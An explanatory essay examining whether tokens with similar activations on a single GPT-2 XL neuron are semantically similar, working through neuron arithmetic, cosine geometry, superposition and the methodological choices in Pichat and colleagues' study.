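# Whether Tokens with Similar Activation on a Single Neuron Are Semantically Similar in Language Models

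## Neurons, activations and the question

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and estimates which piece comes next. Much of its computation happens in small units called neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, for every piece of the text. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually list the pieces of text on which its activation is highest and look for something they have in common. This method raises the question of whether two pieces of text with the same activation on a neuron are related in meaning. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) asked roughly this question in *Neuropsychology of AI* and tested it on GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. Their results led them to think that how close two pieces of text are in activation is largely independent of how close they are in meaning.

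### From text to a neuron's input

GPT-2 XL splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe building its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often. Common words get their own tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces. Capitalization and a preceding space also change the token, so "tobacco" and "Tobacco" are separate tokens. Pichat and colleagues' lists contain many fragments, including "kinderg" and "tizerland", the tail of "Switzerland".

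During training, the model learned a token embedding for each entry in its vocabulary. This embedding is a vector of 1,600 numbers that stays the same wherever the token occurs. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, followed by a feed-forward layer, which works on each token's vector separately. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

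### What one neuron computes

The neurons sit in the feed-forward layers. For a single neuron, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the formula

activation = GELU(w·x + b)

Here x is the token's residual-stream vector at that depth, after a normalisation step that rescales it. The weights w are a list of numbers as long as x, and the bias b is a single number. Training sets both. The dot product w·x is the sum of each entry of x times its matching weight, and adding b gives the neuron's pre-activation.

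*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU, a fixed nonlinear function. GELU multiplies a number z by Φ(z), the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is no greater than z.

For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs instead of 1,600, with x = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.6. The products of the inputs and weights are 0.5, −0.5 and 1.6, which sum to 1.6. Adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 1.0. Since Φ(1.0) is about 0.84, the activation is about 1.0 × 0.84 = 0.84. If the last entry of x changes from 2.0 to −0.5, the pre-activation drops to −1.0 and the activation to about −0.16.

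GELU leaves large positive pre-activations almost unchanged (3.0 becomes 2.996) and maps large negative ones close to zero. In between, its output dips to about −0.17, so a higher pre-activation does not always give a higher output. It does when pre-activations are positive, which is where a neuron's strongest tokens lie.

Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 blocks has 6,400 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream, for a total of 307,200. Pichat and colleagues chose the model partly because OpenAI had published its neurons' activation values in 2023.

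A token's activation on a neuron depends on the surrounding text, because the vector x already contains what the attention layers have added from that text. This is true even in the first block, where attention comes before the feed-forward layer. In a follow-up paper, *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) recount two cases that OpenAI's researchers had found in GPT-2 XL. One neuron activates for "had" only where the text describes something hypothetical, and another activates for "together" only after "get". Gurnee and colleagues, working with smaller GPT-2 models, found a neuron that activates more or less exactly when the *previous* token contains a comma, so its activation hardly depends on the meaning of the current token.

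Pichat and colleagues give each token one number per neuron, its mean activation over the contexts in which it occurred. Averaging can hide a strong response that occurs only in some contexts. If "had" gets an activation of 3.0 in the tenth of its occurrences that are hypothetical and zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.3, and it may be overlooked even though the neuron responds specifically to its hypothetical use. They acknowledge that their approach plays down context in this way.

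### Reading a neuron by its strongest tokens

It is reasonable to look at a neuron's highest activations because its weights w work as a template. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that a neuron's output grows as the input matches that template better. The inputs with the highest activations should then be the clearest examples of whatever the neuron picks out.

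For a long time, people interpreted neurons by hand. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022), a survey of work on feed-forward layers, describes a typical procedure in which researchers collect the texts that activate a unit most and ask human judges what pattern the texts share. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used another model, GPT-4, because manual inspection does not scale to very large networks.

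Researchers who explain a neuron by its strongest inputs assume that those inputs fairly represent everything it responds to. Pichat and colleagues doubt this. They think an explanation drawn only from the few highest activations may describe a narrow part of the neuron's category, so they take the 100 tokens with the highest mean activation on each neuron. This sample is broader, but it is still only about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary.

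It also assumes that the pattern does not depend on which texts the researcher searched. Vijayakumar reports evidence against this from an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an earlier language model. They labelled the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, then repeated this for the same neurons on other datasets. Patterns that looked clear on one dataset turned out to depend on that dataset, an effect they called an "interpretability illusion".

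A neuron may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description of such a neuron is too vague to be useful. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) treats this as a pigeonhole argument, since there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

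Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90 per cent of inputs, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature also registers at about 0.31 of its full strength along its neighbour's direction. This interference is tolerable because two rare features seldom occur together.

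It is uncertain how much of this carries over to GPT-2 XL. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from toy models to real networks, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity, since superposition may account for only some polysemantic neurons. Some neurons are not polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues compared existing GPT-2 models that differed only in the random starting point of their training, and found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that activated on the same inputs. Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

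### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who expects a neuron's tokens to "go together" could mean any of the following:

- Tokens with equal activation are similar in meaning.
- Tokens similar in meaning get similar activations.
- Tokens with higher activation are more similar to one another than tokens with lower activation.

None of these claims implies another. The table shows three possible sets of mean activations for a hypothetical neuron whose strongest tokens are four days of the week and two metals. Exactly one claim is true in each row.

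| The only claim that holds | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday | Friday | copper | zinc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal activation means similar meaning | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Similar meaning brings similar activation | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Higher activation goes with greater similarity | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

In the top row, any two tokens with the same activation are of the same kind. But the days are split between 3.0 and 1.0, with the metals in between, so two days do not necessarily have close activations. The pair with the highest activation is also no more alike than the pair with the lowest.

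In the middle row, the days' activations are all within 0.1 of one another, and so are the metals'. But the days and metals also share the same values. Of the six pairs with equal activation, only two (Monday with Thursday, Tuesday with Friday) match in meaning. Sorting by activation does not separate the days from the metals either, because the upper and lower halves each contain two days and a metal.

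In the last row, the three strongest tokens are all days, while the three weakest are a mixture. The days range in activation from 1.0 to 3.0, and the only two tokens with equal activation are Friday and copper. A researcher who reads only the top of this list will write down "days of the week", which correctly describes the strongest tokens but not all of the weaker ones.

The neuron is polysemantic in every row, so polysemanticity alone does not determine whether tokens with equal activation are similar. A neuron may respond to two unrelated kinds of token at different levels of activation, as in the top row. Only measurement can show whether real neurons do this. The usual way of interpreting neurons relies mostly on the claim about higher activations, which could be true even if equal activation were unrelated to similarity in meaning.

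### Where the question came from

Pichat and colleagues took the question from cognitive psychology, where researchers have long argued over whether people sort things into categories by similarity. In their account, Eleanor Rosch proposed in 1975 that people judge an item by its resemblance to a prototype, the most typical member of the category (a robin, say, for birds). Nelson Goodman had objected in 1972 that similarity is too loose a notion to explain categories, because how similar two things are depends on which respects one chooses to compare. Lance Rips added in 1989 that people also draw on general knowledge, and that an item can become more similar to a category's members without becoming more of a member. Among similarity's defenders, Robert Goldstone replied in 1994 that the instability of similarity is no objection if categories are themselves flexible.

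To apply the dispute to a language model, Pichat and colleagues treat each neuron as having a category of its own. A token's mean activation stands for its degree of membership, and the cosine similarity of two token embeddings (1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) stands for their similarity. But Rosch's similarity is between an item and the prototype, while the test on GPT-2 XL compares two items with each other. In an example from Pichat and colleagues, the prototype has properties 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an item with properties 1, 2, 5 and 6 and another with 7, 8, 3 and 4 can both belong to the category. Each shares two properties with the prototype, but they share none with each other. Pichat and colleagues say only that a link between membership and similarity would "likely" show up as a link between closeness in activation and closeness in embedding. Their caution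 is warranted, because one could agree with Rosch entirely and still expect two tokens with equal activation to have nothing in common.

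## What equal activation implies about two inputs

The way a neuron computes its activation also gives little reason to expect tokens with equal activation to be similar. A neuron reduces 1,600 numbers to one, so very different inputs can produce the same activation. Geometry shows how different two such inputs can be and how similar they should be on average.

### Inputs on the same plane

The neuron in the earlier example had weights w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and bias b = −0.6, and the input x = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) gave it a pre-activation of 1.0. The input y = (−0.5, 1.0, 2.0) reverses the sign of the first two entries but gives the same pre-activation, and therefore the same output. Its products with the weights are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.6, which again sum to 1.6, and adding the bias gives 1.0.

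If w·x + b equals w·y + b, then w·(x − y) = 0, so the difference between the two inputs is perpendicular to w. All inputs with the same pre-activation therefore lie on one hyperplane perpendicular to w, which has 1,599 dimensions in GPT-2 XL. They have the same component along w but can differ in any direction perpendicular to it.

LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the neuron, restricts all inputs a little further. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) splits it into two parts. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, which makes the vector perpendicular to (1, 1, ..., 1). It then divides by the standard deviation, which gives the vector a length of √d, where d is the number of entries. In GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600, so the length is 40. With the average, length and pre-activation all fixed, two inputs can still differ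 in 1,597 independent ways.

The length varies slightly in practice. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) points out that a small constant in the denominator keeps the length at or just under √d. LayerNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which stretches the sphere of possible inputs into an ellipsoid. Gurnee and colleagues remove this stretching by folding the learned factors into the neuron's weights, so that the neuron computes the same number from the unstretched input. Below, w means these adjusted weights.

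### How similar the inputs should be

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If c is the cosine between x and w, then

pre-activation = (length of w) × (length of x) × c + b

For a given neuron, b and the length of w are constant, and the length of x is nearly constant, so inputs with equal pre-activation have nearly equal c.

Since length does not affect a cosine, we can rescale w, x and y to length 1. Each input then consists of a part along w and a remainder perpendicular to it:

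x = c·w + √(1 − c²)·u

y = c·w + √(1 − c²)·v

Here u and v have length 1 and are perpendicular to w. When we take the dot product of x and y, the terms that combine w with u or v vanish, which leaves

cos(x, y) = c² + (1 − c²)r

where r is the cosine between u and v. In the three-input example, c is 0.508 and r is 0.358, so the cosine between the two inputs is 0.258 + 0.742 × 0.358 = 0.524.

The same formula appears in other fields. The LessWrong forum post *when is correlation transitive* derives it for correlations, which behave like cosines. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) derives it from the law of cosines on a sphere.

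The lowest possible similarity comes from remainders that point in opposite directions. Then r = −1 and the cosine is 2c² − 1. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives this bound from the fact that the angle between x and y cannot exceed the sum of their angles with w. If both are 60 degrees from w, they can be up to 120 degrees apart, for a cosine of −0.5. (Schubert's text gives 0 for this case, but his formula gives −0.5.)

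If the remainders are unrelated, r averages zero, so the expected cosine is c². The LessWrong post proves this for random directions by symmetry, since u and −u are equally likely and their contributions cancel.

| Cosine c of both inputs with w | Lowest possible cosine between the inputs | Expected cosine if the remainders are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.92 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
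| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Equal pre-activation guarantees a positive cosine between two inputs only if c, the cosine of each input with the neuron's weight vector, is above about 0.71. If the remainders, the parts of the inputs perpendicular to that vector, point in random directions, the cosine r between them is very unlikely to be near −1 or 1. *Observable Propagation* (2023) uses the fact that the squared dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed one averages 1 divided by the number of dimensions. With about 1,600 dimensions, r is typically about 0.025 in magnitude. At c = 0.5, about 95 per cent of input pairs would have cosines between 0.21 and 0.29.

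It's hard to say which row of the table describes real neurons, because nobody seems to have published cosines between neurons' input weights and the vectors they receive. If the two directions were unrelated, c would be very small. *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) puts the expected size of a random cosine at about 0.8/√d, which is 0.02 for GPT-2 XL. In the transformer it describes, weights and inputs all have length 1, so the dot product is c itself. The nonlinear function would be almost linear over values this small, so the model multiplies them by √d.

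A trained neuron should do better than chance on its strongest tokens, but c may still be small. Several of the tokens that Pichat and colleagues list have mean activations between 1 and 3.5. Suppose a neuron has a w of length 1 and no bias. Since its inputs have length 40, a pre-activation of 3.0 requires a c of only 0.075, and the expected cosine between two such inputs is below 0.01. A c of 0.5 would give a pre-activation of 20. This is only an illustration, since a shorter w or a negative bias raises the c that a given activation requires. But it shows that an input can activate a neuron strongly while being nearly perpendicular to its weights.

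### Higher activation matters, closer activation hardly does

If the two inputs have different cosines with w, c₁ and c₂, the same steps give

cos(x, y) = c₁c₂ + √((1 − c₁²)(1 − c₂²))·r

If two inputs have cosines c₁ and c₂ with the neuron's weight vector w, and their components orthogonal to w are unrelated, the expected cosine between the inputs is c₁c₂. Two inputs that both have a cosine of 0.5 with w therefore have an expected similarity of 0.25. If one of them has a cosine of 0.9 instead, the expected similarity rises to 0.45, even though their activations are now far apart.

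If the average of c₁ and c₂ is fixed, their product is slightly larger when they are closer together. For an average m and a gap g, the product is m² − g²/4. Cosines of 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.2475, while two cosines of 0.5 give 0.25. Tokens adjacent in a ranking by activation have much smaller gaps than this, so making their activations exactly equal should add practically nothing to their similarity.

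Of the three claims about a neuron's tokens, the arithmetic best supports the one about higher activation, and Pichat and colleagues later reported that similarity rises with activation. However, the expected cosine is quadratic in c, so raising c from 0.05 to 0.10 raises it only from 0.0025 to 0.01, which would be very hard to detect. A large rise among tokens with small c would have to come from the remainders becoming more alike, not from the shared direction w.

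Similar tokens do not necessarily get similar activations. Two identical inputs must have the same activation, and a large enough gap between c₁ and c₂ limits how similar the inputs can be. With cosines of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the similarity cannot exceed about 0.61. But this limit is weak when both cosines are small. An input perpendicular to w and one with c = 0.2 can still have a cosine of 0.98 with each other. If 0 to 0.2 covers most of a neuron's working range, two almost identical inputs could be at opposite ends of that range.

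### Remainders in real text

The c² estimate assumes that the remainders are unrelated. In real text they often aren't.

One reason is that a model's vectors may all lean in a common direction. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last hidden states of different prompts, layer by layer. The average cosine is around 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models and around 0.8 in Pythia, with little change across layers. These are cosines between whole vectors, but if w is nearly perpendicular to the common direction, the remainders will have similar values. It helps to rearrange the formula as

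cos(x, y) = r + (1 − r)c²

At c = 0.5, an r of 0.8 gives a high cosine of 0.85, but equal activation contributes only 0.05 of it. Two inputs unrelated to the neuron (c = 0) would have a cosine of 0.8 at the same r.

Vectors also form clusters. Loshchilov and colleagues found them among the token embeddings of their own model, and suggest that they reflect natural patterns in language. They also found that dot products between embeddings tended to be higher in an ordinary GPT model than in theirs. Days of the week, for example, probably share much more than one direction. Suppose a neuron responds to days and to metals, all at c = 0.5, and that r is 0.6 between two days and 0 between a day and a metal. Then two days have a cosine of 0.70, while a day and a metal have a cosine of 0.25. The neuron gives all of them the same activation, so the difference in similarity comes entirely from information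 the activation does not carry.

A cosine above c² is therefore evidence that the two inputs have something else in common. The LessWrong post makes this point about correlations. If A and C each correlate at 0.5 with B, and at 0.4 with each other, the excess over 0.25 suggests another factor behind all three. A reader commented that a causal model of what drives the correlations is better, and the post's author agreed that the product estimate is useful only when nothing else is known. For a neuron, we also know that training adjusted w on the same kind of text that supplies the inputs. The inputs that align best with w are therefore unlikely to be a random selection, and I expect their remainders to be related more often than not.

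### From pre-activations to the numbers researchers compare

The argument so far concerns equal pre-activations, but researchers compare activations, and under GELU two different negative pre-activations can give the same activation. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives GELU's slope as Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the height of the normal curve at z. The slope is zero at about z = −0.75, where GELU reaches its minimum. Pre-activations of −0.30 and −1.39, on opposite sides of that point, both give an activation of about −0.11. Two inputs with this activation may therefore lie on different planes, with different values of c.

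The problem is worse for activations near zero. A pre-activation of exactly 0 and every pre-activation below about −3 give activations that round to 0.00, so equal activation among inactive tokens implies almost nothing. The number of tokens with near-zero activations depends on the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with counterparts in other models usually have negative pre-activations and occasionally very positive ones, while the pre-activations of other neurons roughly follow a normal distribution. Neither problem affects positive activations, except those very close to zero.

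Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers computed from the same input. One is a plain dot product, and the other is a dot product passed through a nonlinear function. An activation of 6 could come from 2 × 3 or from 1 × 6, so inputs with equal activation need not lie on the same plane. According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), the weight vectors for the two dot products are close to perpendicular in most such neurons, so the two factors depend on different directions. Equal activation should therefore imply even less in these models than in GPT-2 XL.

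Equal mean activation across contexts constrains the inputs even less. Two tokens can have the same mean even if their individual activations are quite different, so none of the first token's inputs has to lie on the same plane as any of the second's. Even without GELU, equal mean activation would not imply that the two tokens' average inputs have the same cosine with w, because those averages can differ in length. The average of several vectors of length 40 is shorter than 40 unless they all point the same way, and how much shorter depends on how much the token's inputs vary.

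Finally, Pichat and colleagues measure similarity between token embeddings, which are not what the neuron receives. They acknowledge that the embedding space differs from the spaces in which the neurons work. Before a token's vector reaches a neuron, the model adds information about the token's position and the output of earlier layers. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in OPT, a family of models from Meta, most layers change the vector's direction very little, but the first layer changes it much more. If GPT-2 XL behaves similarly, embeddings poorly approximate the inputs to neurons after the first layer.

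The product rule gives a rough estimate of how much similarity is lost between inputs and embeddings. If each embedding has a cosine of 0.7 with its input, and the rest of each embedding is unrelated to the other embedding and its input, the expected cosine between the two embeddings is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times the cosine between the inputs. An expected similarity of 0.25 between inputs would therefore shrink to about 0.12 between embeddings, not counting any similarity that all embeddings share.

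## Choosing the tokens and the similarity measure

A neuron's arithmetic does not determine how semantically similar tokens with equal activation are, so this has to be measured. The result depends on which tokens are compared and how their similarity is scored. Pichat and colleagues had reasons for comparing the 100 tokens with the highest mean activation and scoring their similarity by the cosine between their embeddings, but these choices leave out much of what a neuron does.

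### Mean activation or activation in context

The data come from OpenAI's 2023 project. According to Pichat and colleagues' follow-up paper, OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 XL on many 64-token sequences taken at random from the model's training text and recorded every neuron's activation on every token.

OpenAI's README for the release, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists several kinds of file for each neuron. One kind holds text sequences with an activation for each token, including the sequences with the highest activations, random samples from several quantiles and a completely random sample. Another holds the tokens with the highest average activations, along with those averages. These lists match the data that Pichat and colleagues describe, so the studies probably used them. OpenAI does not state in the README how many texts went into the averages or whether a token had to occur a minimum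 number of times.

A token's mean activation is unreliable when it is averaged over only a few occurrences. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the activations divided by the square root of the number of occurrences. If a token's activation has a standard deviation of 1 across contexts, the standard error is 0.5 after 4 occurrences and 0.05 after 400. Trusting the second decimal place takes a standard error of roughly 0.005, which would require 40,000 occurrences.

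Rare tokens have the least reliable averages, so some will reach the top 100 only because they happened to occur in contexts where the neuron activates strongly. The lists contain many uncommon fragments, though some of these may belong there. The fragment "tizerland", for example, nearly always occurs in the same word, so its activation may vary little and a few occurrences may be enough for a reliable average.

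The recorded activations also contain a small error. In August 2023, OpenAI added a notice to the README explaining that its researchers had run the GPT-2 models with an optimized version of GELU instead of the original. In GPT-2 small, the median difference from the correct activation was 0.009, and 1 per cent of activations were off by more than 0.084. The notice has no figures for GPT-2 XL.

In the first layer, two inputs with the same pre-activation still get the same activation, because the same wrong function is applied to both. From the second layer on, the inputs are slightly wrong too. In either layer, two tokens with the same mean activation may shift by different amounts, because the error depends on the pre-activation and the same mean can come from different sets of pre-activations. A shift of 0.009 is almost 0.01, the precision at which Pichat and colleagues later count two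 mean activations as equal.

Still, mean activation suits their similarity measure, because a token embedding is the same in every context and it makes sense to pair it with a single activation. Pichat and colleagues add that tokens with high mean activations are less sensitive to context. This is plausible, since a token that activates a neuron in only a few contexts will rarely have a high mean. But it also means that the selection favours the part of a neuron's behaviour that depends least on context.

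One could measure how much variation the averages leave out. The variance of a neuron's activation equals the variance of the token means (weighted by how often each token occurs) plus the average variance within a token across its contexts. If the first part is 0.3 and the second 0.7, the current token's identity accounts for 30 per cent of the variance. The studies of GPT-2 XL do not report this split.

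OpenAI's researchers made a related comparison, using a baseline that looks up a neuron's activation from the token alone. One of the researchers found many of the less trivial neurons, such as one for similes, by comparing neurons with baselines like this. A neuron that responds to similes would look unremarkable in a list of average activations for each token, because almost any word can be part of a simile.

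Such neurons occur even in the first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) looks for them in GPT-2 small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL. It approximates what an attention head responds to at each place in the text as the sum of a part that depends on the token there and a part that depends on its position. This makes it easier to work out what the surrounding text contributes to a neuron's input. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons in GPT-2 models that depend on a token's position or on the topic of the text. They compared neurons by correlating their activations occurrence by occurrence over 100 million tokens, which keeps the variation that averaging removes.

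The README describes a third option, ranking tokens by their connection to the neuron without running the model on any text. For each token, OpenAI multiplies the embedding by the layer's learned normalisation factors and then takes the dot product with the neuron's input weights. This calculation ignores position, attention and the bias. The ranking has no sampling error, but it reflects how the neuron would respond to a bare embedding, an input it never receives.

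### How many tokens, and from which layers

OpenAI wrote each neuron's explanation from only the five text sequences with the highest activations. According to Pichat and colleagues, its researchers found that adding more sequences did not significantly improve how well the explanations predicted activations, and that adding weaker activations made the predictions worse. That is a good reason to use few examples when the aim is a short explanation, but testing whether tokens with closer activations are also closer in meaning requires tokens whose activations differ.

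A sample from the whole range of a neuron's activations would include weak activations as well as strong ones. EleutherAI, a research group that tests explanations of model components, draws seven examples from each tenth of the activation distribution, 70 in total, so that weak activations count as much as strong ones.

The top 100 tokens lie between these two approaches. Pichat and colleagues leave out tokens with weaker activations because they think tokens outside a neuron's category are unlikely to be similar except by chance. They may be right, but this is close to what the study sets out to test. If weakly activating tokens are unrelated to one another, they would be a useful comparison for the strongly activating ones.

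Restricting the range also makes any relationship harder to see. Suppose that, across the whole vocabulary, a token's activation has a correlation of r = 0.5 with its similarity to the neuron's most typical token. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy everywhere, the correlation within a narrower range is

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

where k is the standard deviation of activation in the narrower range divided by that in the whole vocabulary. If k is 0.2, the correlation drops from 0.5 to about 0.11. A weak relationship among the top 100 tokens is therefore compatible with a much stronger one across the vocabulary. The restriction also removes every token with a negative mean activation, unless a neuron has fewer than 100 tokens with positive ones.

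Pichat and colleagues then compare only successive pairs, which are tokens next to each other in the ranking by mean activation. A list of 100 tokens has 99 such pairs, or 2 per cent of the 4,950 possible ones. Since all of these pairs are close in activation, one can't tell whether they are any more similar than pairs that are far apart.

OpenAI released explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but Pichat and colleagues used only the first two of its 48 layers, for simplicity. Those layers contain 12,800 neurons, about 4 per cent of the total. They are probably the best place for a test based on token embeddings, because few other layers have added to the vector by then. They may also be the least interesting place to look for meaning, because in earlier work that Pichat and colleagues cite, early layers responded more to the form of words and deeper layers more to syntax and meaning.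 If GPT-2 XL follows this pattern, its early neurons may group tokens by form, and a later neuron could give a different result.

### What a cosine between embeddings measures

Suppose a model has embeddings with four entries instead of 1,600:

- copper = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- Monday = (0, 1, 0, 1)
- Friday = (0, 0.8, 0.6, 1)

All three vectors have length √2, so the cosine of any two is their dot product divided by 2. Monday and Friday have a dot product of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so their cosine is 0.9. Copper has a dot product of 1 with either day, so its cosine with each is 0.5.

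The cosine of 0.5 between copper and Monday doesn't indicate moderate similarity, because it comes entirely from the last entry, which is the same for every token in this small vocabulary. Without that entry, the cosine is 0 for copper and Monday and 0.8 for Monday and Friday. With the entry set to 1, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.9, and with it set to 2, they are 0.8 and 0.96. The days are always more similar to each other than to copper, but the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.16 as the shared entry grows.

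In general, if each token's own part has length 1 and all tokens share a perpendicular part of length m, a cosine of s between the own parts becomes

(s + m²) / (1 + m²)

When vectors share a direction, their cosine similarities are all higher and differ less from one another. Researchers call vectors anisotropic when they are concentrated in a narrow cone like this. The hidden states of Llama and Pythia also tend toward a common direction, but the strength of that tendency does not apply to token embeddings.

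To interpret a cosine, one needs to know what unrelated tokens typically get. This is easy to compute for a whole vocabulary. Scale every embedding to length 1, take the average of the scaled vectors, and square its length. The result is the average cosine over all pairs of tokens, because the dot product of an average with itself is the average of all the dot products. (It includes each token paired with itself, but with 50,257 tokens this makes almost no difference.)

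Pichat and colleagues do not report this baseline for GPT-2 XL. If it were 0.05, an average of 0.38 between successive pairs would mean that a neuron's strongest tokens have much in common, but if it were 0.35, the same average would mean very little.

Their results suggest that the baseline is above zero. Without a shared direction, unrelated embeddings would have cosines close to zero, about half of them negative. Yet the lowest cosine among a neuron's successive pairs averages 0.06 in layer 0 and 0.10 in layer 1, even though some of these pairs, such as "Cinderella" and "drinkers", seem unrelated. These averages don't measure the baseline itself, because tokens on the same neuron's list may also be more alike than randomly chosen tokens.

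### Frequency, spelling and fragments

Even with a baseline, the cosine similarity between two tokens' embeddings depends on more than their meanings. One reason is that GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to read and predict tokens (see the definitions in the README). To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final vector with every embedding in the vocabulary. Each training step moves the correct token's embedding towards that vector and all the others slightly away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so this part of training mostly moves its embedding away, in much the same direction as the embeddings of other rare tokens. Two tokens can therefore end up with similar embeddings partly because both are rare.

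Tokens that differ only in a capital letter or a preceding space are likely to have similar embeddings. A high cosine between neighbours in a neuron's list can therefore come from two forms of the same word, such as "tobacco" and "Tobacco".

Fragments have the opposite effect. "Kinderg" is almost always followed by "arten", so the fragment's embedding mainly has to help the model predict the next piece. The model can compute the meaning once it has processed the whole word, so the embedding of "Kinderg" need not be close to that of "school".

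The lowest cosines in the GPT-2 XL study suggest that incomplete words often lower the measured similarity. Pichat and colleagues list ten successive pairs on neuron 16 in layer 0 whose cosines are unusually low for that neuron, including "delet" with "listens", "interven" with "opens", and "retrie" with "Takes". All ten pairs contain a fragment, which is a truncated verb in nine of them and "Doesn" in the tenth. If the words are completed, most pairs consist of two verbs. The three examples of low cosines in the main text also contain fragments: "kinderg" appears next to both "Library" and "menu", and "cogn" next to "Eleanor". At least some of the breaks in meaning the study reports may therefore come from the embeddings of incomplete words.

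A neuron's top 100 tokens may contain more fragments and rare tokens than the vocabulary as a whole, so baseline pairs drawn from the whole vocabulary may differ from them in more than activation. Drawing the baseline pairs at random from the same top 100 avoids most of this problem, and shows whether tokens with closer activations are more similar in meaning than other tokens on the list. A second baseline of pairs from the whole vocabulary, preferably matched for frequency and spelling, shows whether tokens on the list are more similar to each other than tokens in general.

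### The same pairs in four sets of embeddings

As a check, Pichat and colleagues also computed the cosines with three text-embedding models, which turn a word or a passage into a vector. The table gives the values for successive pairs, averaged over the 6,400 neurons in each layer.

| Embeddings | Mean, layer 0 | Standard deviation, layer 0 | Lowest pair, layer 0 | Mean, layer 1 | Standard deviation, layer 1 | Lowest pair, layer 1 |
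|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Alibaba (gte-large-en-v1.5) | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Mixedbread (mxbai-embed-large-v1) | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| WhereIsAI (UAE-Large-V1) | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Pichat and colleagues call a cosine below 0.5 relatively low. By that standard, the same pairs of tokens are dissimilar on average in GPT-2 XL's embeddings but similar in the other three sets, so no single cut-off can work for all four. A layer-0 pair with a cosine of 0.50 in GPT-2 XL's embeddings is 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is equivalent to a cosine of about 0.59 in Mixedbread's.

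A shared direction would produce higher means and smaller spreads, but it can't explain the whole difference. If a shared direction halved the spread, the formula above would turn a mean of 0.38 into 0.69, well above any of the three means. The models also give high similarity scores to different pairs, because they were trained on different tasks.

Pichat and colleagues trust GPT-2 XL's embeddings most because the neurons belong to GPT-2 XL and because the other models split text differently, so a fragment such as "tizerland" may not be a unit for them. This argument is sound. For example, on the first neuron of each layer, the highest cosine between neighbours is 1.00 in all three text-embedding models but 0.92 or 0.86 in GPT-2 XL's embeddings. This is probably because the other models ignore capital letters or a preceding space, so that two GPT-2 tokens become the same text.

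The other reason is less convincing. They take the wider spread of GPT-2 XL's cosines as a sign that its embeddings discriminate better. They cite the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0.42 in layer 0 compared with 0.13 or 0.14. But a shared direction lowers this coefficient without changing the order of the pairs. In the example with copper and the two days, the model distinguishes the same tokens whether the shared entry is 1 or 2. Noise can also widen the spread. Finding out which embeddings discriminate better would require comparing their cosines with an independent judgement of meaning.

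The three text-embedding models agree closely with one another, which Pichat and colleagues take as evidence that they are reliable. However, developers trained all three for much the same purpose, so they may share mistakes. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between, for example, one of them and a group of human readers would be.

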